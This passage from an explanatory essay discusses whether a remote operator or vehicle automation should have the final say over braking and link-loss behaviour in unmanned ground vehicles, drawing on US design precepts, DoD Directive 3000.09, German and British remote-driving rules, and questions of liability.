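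Under DSP-8, the vehicle should have an abort function that puts it in a safe state, whether or not the operator can communicate with it at that moment. The precept does not specify who or what triggers the function, so software on the vehicle could do it after link loss. In both cases, the operator or commander can end what the autonomy is doing, and the design should not let the autonomy prevent this.

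The guide defines a safe state as one with an acceptable level of risk for the current mode and surroundings. Its example is a loaded weapon, which is unsafe in transit but acceptable when engaging a target. Similarly, a stationary cart is safe in a depot but perhaps not on a road under fire, so an abort that always stops the cart where it is would not satisfy DSP-8 everywhere.

Under DSP-9, designers should separate safety-significant software from the rest, both physically and functionally. For automatic braking, this could mean putting a small, separate computer between the driving computer and the brakes. The arbiter should also run there. If it ran on the driving computer, a fault in the autonomy could change the priority order, and the operator's push-through might never reach the brakes. Separate hardware doesn't help if both computers rely on the same lidar. DSP-10 addresses that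 weakness with guidance to minimise failures with a common cause.

The automation in the walking-robot trial learned to predict its operator's commands. Under DSP-13, newly learned behaviour should not affect safety until someone has validated it, and under OSP-11 the operator should be able to switch learning off. A braking function that gradually learned to intervene less for an operator who takes risks would violate DSP-13 if the change took effect without validation.

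The guide describes "deterministic checkpoints", where a person or a simple, testable program reviews the complex software's planned actions and can step in. It cites a standard for unmanned aircraft in which a safety monitor hands control to a recovery function when the main software behaves incorrectly. Overriding a remote operator uses much the same structure, with a person in place of the complex software. However, the guide presents checkpoints as limits on machines, so a designer who uses this architecture to limit people cannot claim the guide's official endorsement.

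### Armed vehicles that lose contact

Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), known as Directive 3000.09, prohibited such weapons on unmanned vehicles from selecting and engaging new targets by themselves if communications failed or deteriorated.

If an operator selects a particular enemy vehicle and the link then fails, the rule would allow the armed UGV to keep engaging that vehicle but not to switch to another that drives into view. An operator could also select a specific group of targets in advance.

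That sentence is no longer in the directive. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* replaced the earlier text in January 2023 and has no separate clause on lost communications. People who cite the rule as current policy are citing a cancelled document, although much of the rule's effect survives in other provisions.

Under the 2023 text, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a specific group of targets in advance, such as one particular formation of tanks, but not "any tank of this model." A weapon that can select and engage targets without further operator input is an autonomous weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon avoids the special senior review only if it has no mode meant to work autonomously, and a link-loss mode that picks new targets is such a mode. Unless another exemption applied, a vehicle with that mode would need approval from two under secretaries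 of defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and a similar approval before fielding.

Another provision works almost like a fallback rule. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. Without a link it can't get that input, so it must break off when it reaches those limits.

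The old rule was still clearer for an engineer because it required a design that would not select new targets after link loss, whereas the 2023 exemption depends on how the makers intend the weapon to work. A fault that made a semi-autonomous weapon pick its own target would not obviously change the weapon's category. The 2023 text addresses such faults through testing and a general duty to minimise failures, which it defines to include jamming and degraded communications.

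Both versions allowed exceptions. Under the 2012 text, a weapon outside the standard categories could go forward with senior approval. The 2023 text also lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

Under an exemption in the 2023 text that matters particularly for UGVs, a weapon defending a remotely piloted or autonomous vehicle can select and engage objects, such as incoming drones, without the senior review if an operator supervises it. Supervision means that the operator can step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, which is impossible when the link fails. One could argue that the exemption still applies during an outage, because the definition refers to what the weapon's design allows. Holding fire would be more faithful to the exemption's purpose, but then jamming the link would also disable the vehicle's defence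 against drones.

The directive may soon change. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that ordered an update within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. The deadline fell in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also reported. By early December there was no clear public sign of a finished revision, so the 2023 version appears to remain in force. The department's strictness in applying it is also hard to judge because, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about how it has applied the directive to particular weapons.

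CSIS argues that the new version should also cover software that assigns targets to many vehicles at once. This matters when communications fail, because an armed UGV might lose contact with its operator but stay connected to such software through other vehicles. If the software then sent it a target, neither the UGV nor a person would have chosen that target. The definition should depend on whether a human selected the target, wherever the software runs.

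Both versions of the directive exclude unarmed vehicles, so neither governs whether a supply cart may brake against its operator's command or drive home by itself.

### Remote driving on German and British roads

Road authorities have concentrated on what happens when a vehicle loses its remote driver. Germany has allowed remote driving on public roads since December 2025 under a five-year trial regulation, but only in officially approved operating areas. The regulation requires a system for minimal risk manoeuvres, distinct from emergency braking.

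A minimal risk manoeuvre has to work even on an empty bend, where there is no obstacle to trigger the emergency brakes. A company therefore can't meet the requirement by relying on the car's existing automatic braking, which matches Brettin and colleagues' objection. But the requirement concerns an absent driver, and doesn't specify what happens when a driver who is present wants to continue and the automation would stop the car.

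In February 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, recommended banning companies from driving vehicles on public roads from beyond line of sight, with no safety driver on board, unless they first obtained approval based on a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the longer term, the Commission wanted a licensing scheme for remote-driving companies. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals mainly with vehicles that drive themselves and did not set up that scheme.

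Under a safety case, the company decides whether the operator or the automation has priority, but it must justify its choice. A firm that moves empty hire cars at 20 mph could argue for automatic braking that nobody can override, since a stranded car is mostly a nuisance. A firm that drives trucks across a level crossing would have to explain how a truck that stops on the rails after a false detection gets clear. The regulator could ask either firm for the rate of false interventions on the actual route, how often operators override them, and what happened afterwards.

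This flexibility suits a technology that is still changing, and a fixed rule written for cars might be wrong for carts. But two companies could get approval for opposite designs, so a driver who changed employers might find that holding the same button released the brake in one vehicle and did nothing in the other. To prevent this, DSP-15 in the American guide recommends common controls for functions such as manual override.

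### Arguments for the person and for the machine

The best argument for giving the operator the final say is that the operator knows what the trip is for. Software can measure the distance to a barrier, but it can't judge whether breaking through will save the soldier on board. However, knowing the mission doesn't help an operator who hasn't noticed the hazard on a delayed video feed with a narrow field of view.

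The main reason to let automation override the operator is that it reacts faster, but this advantage ends when the vehicle stops. The operator then has time to study the camera image, ask a colleague or send up a drone, so reaction time no longer justifies letting the software keep the vehicle stopped. This is a good reason to let the automation stop the vehicle and the operator decide whether it moves again, except where people near the vehicle would bear the risk.

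Protecting bystanders is the strongest reason to prevent operators from overriding some automatic interventions. A remote operator is in no danger from the vehicle and may be under pressure to finish the trip, while a pedestrian hasn't agreed to the risk. But stopping can also harm bystanders, as in the simulated rear-end collisions, so this argument supports automatic braking that accounts for the surroundings more than braking that always overrides the operator.

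Opponents can exploit either choice. If nobody can cancel the automatic brake, an enemy can halt a supply route with a few dummies in uniform. Letting the operator cancel everything gives the same power to an intruder who takes over the operator's station. Requiring separate credentials to override the brake would help against the intruder but would slow the response.

Much of the disagreement comes down to whether an operator's objection is good evidence that the software is wrong. With the earlier detector, there is a 9% chance that an intervention is warranted. Suppose that an accident costs 1,000 in arbitrary units. Continuing is then the better choice only if staying blocked costs more than

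0.09 × 1,000 / 0.91 ≈ 99

Now the operator objects. If operators object to 95% of false interventions and 30% of warranted ones, the chance that this intervention is warranted falls to about 3%:

(0.09 × 0.30) / (0.09 × 0.30 + 0.91 × 0.95) ≈ 0.03

The break-even cost falls to about 31, so the vehicle should yield to the operator much more readily. But if operators object to warranted interventions as often as to false ones, their objections carry no information and the figure stays at 99. A designer could measure both rates in trials before deciding how much authority to give the operator. Only crews who object selectively should have the final say on that terrain.

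Requiring a deliberate push-through prevents slips, such as a sleeve catching the stick, but not honest mistakes. An operator who is wrongly sure that there is no ditch will hold the button for as long as the design requires.

### Who answers for the result

Software can't be held liable or court-martialled, so when it overrules a person, responsibility falls on the people who built, approved, switched on or relied on it. The 2023 directive takes this approach for weapons. Those who authorise, direct or operate them must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, and Department of Defense personnel remain responsible for the AI they use.

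Under the Law Commission's advice, a remote driver should answer for bad driving much as a driver in the car would, but the company should answer for faults beyond the driver's control, such as a failed connection. By the same reasoning, an operator should not answer for a collision caused by a brake that came on wrongly and that the operator could not cancel.

| What happened | Who probably has most to answer for |
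|---|---|
| The software braked wrongly and nobody could cancel it | The maker, and whoever approved that design for the route |
| The software missed a hazard that the operator could see | The operator, unless the company had encouraged reliance on the software |
| The software missed a hazard that the operator could not see | The maker or the company |
| The operator pushed through a correct warning | The operator, less so if most earlier warnings had been false |
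| Someone had switched the function off beforehand | Whoever switched it off, and anyone who sent the vehicle out knowing that |

These rules are starting points, and real cases will mix them. An operator who drives on despite a correct warning, after ninety false ones, has made a mistake that the maker could have predicted. The formal right to decide also means little without the time and information to use it. The Patriot crews had a veto, but blaming them alone for the aircraft they shot down would have left the system's faults in place.

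Liability rules can allow an injured person to receive compensation while the company, the manufacturer and their insurers are still disputing the software's role. German law generally makes a vehicle's keeper liable for injuries caused by its operation, even if the keeper was not at fault. The Law Commission likewise wanted victims of remote driving to receive compensation without having to prove who was to blame.

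That argument requires a record of each intervention. The vehicle should store the operator's command, the command it carried out, the hazard the software reported, and any push-through. It should also store the age of the image on the operator's screen, because a driver who hit a stump visible to the camera may have been looking at an image from before the stump came into view. The Tesla filings lack this detail, so they don't show whether any software was checking the remote operators' commands before the crashes.
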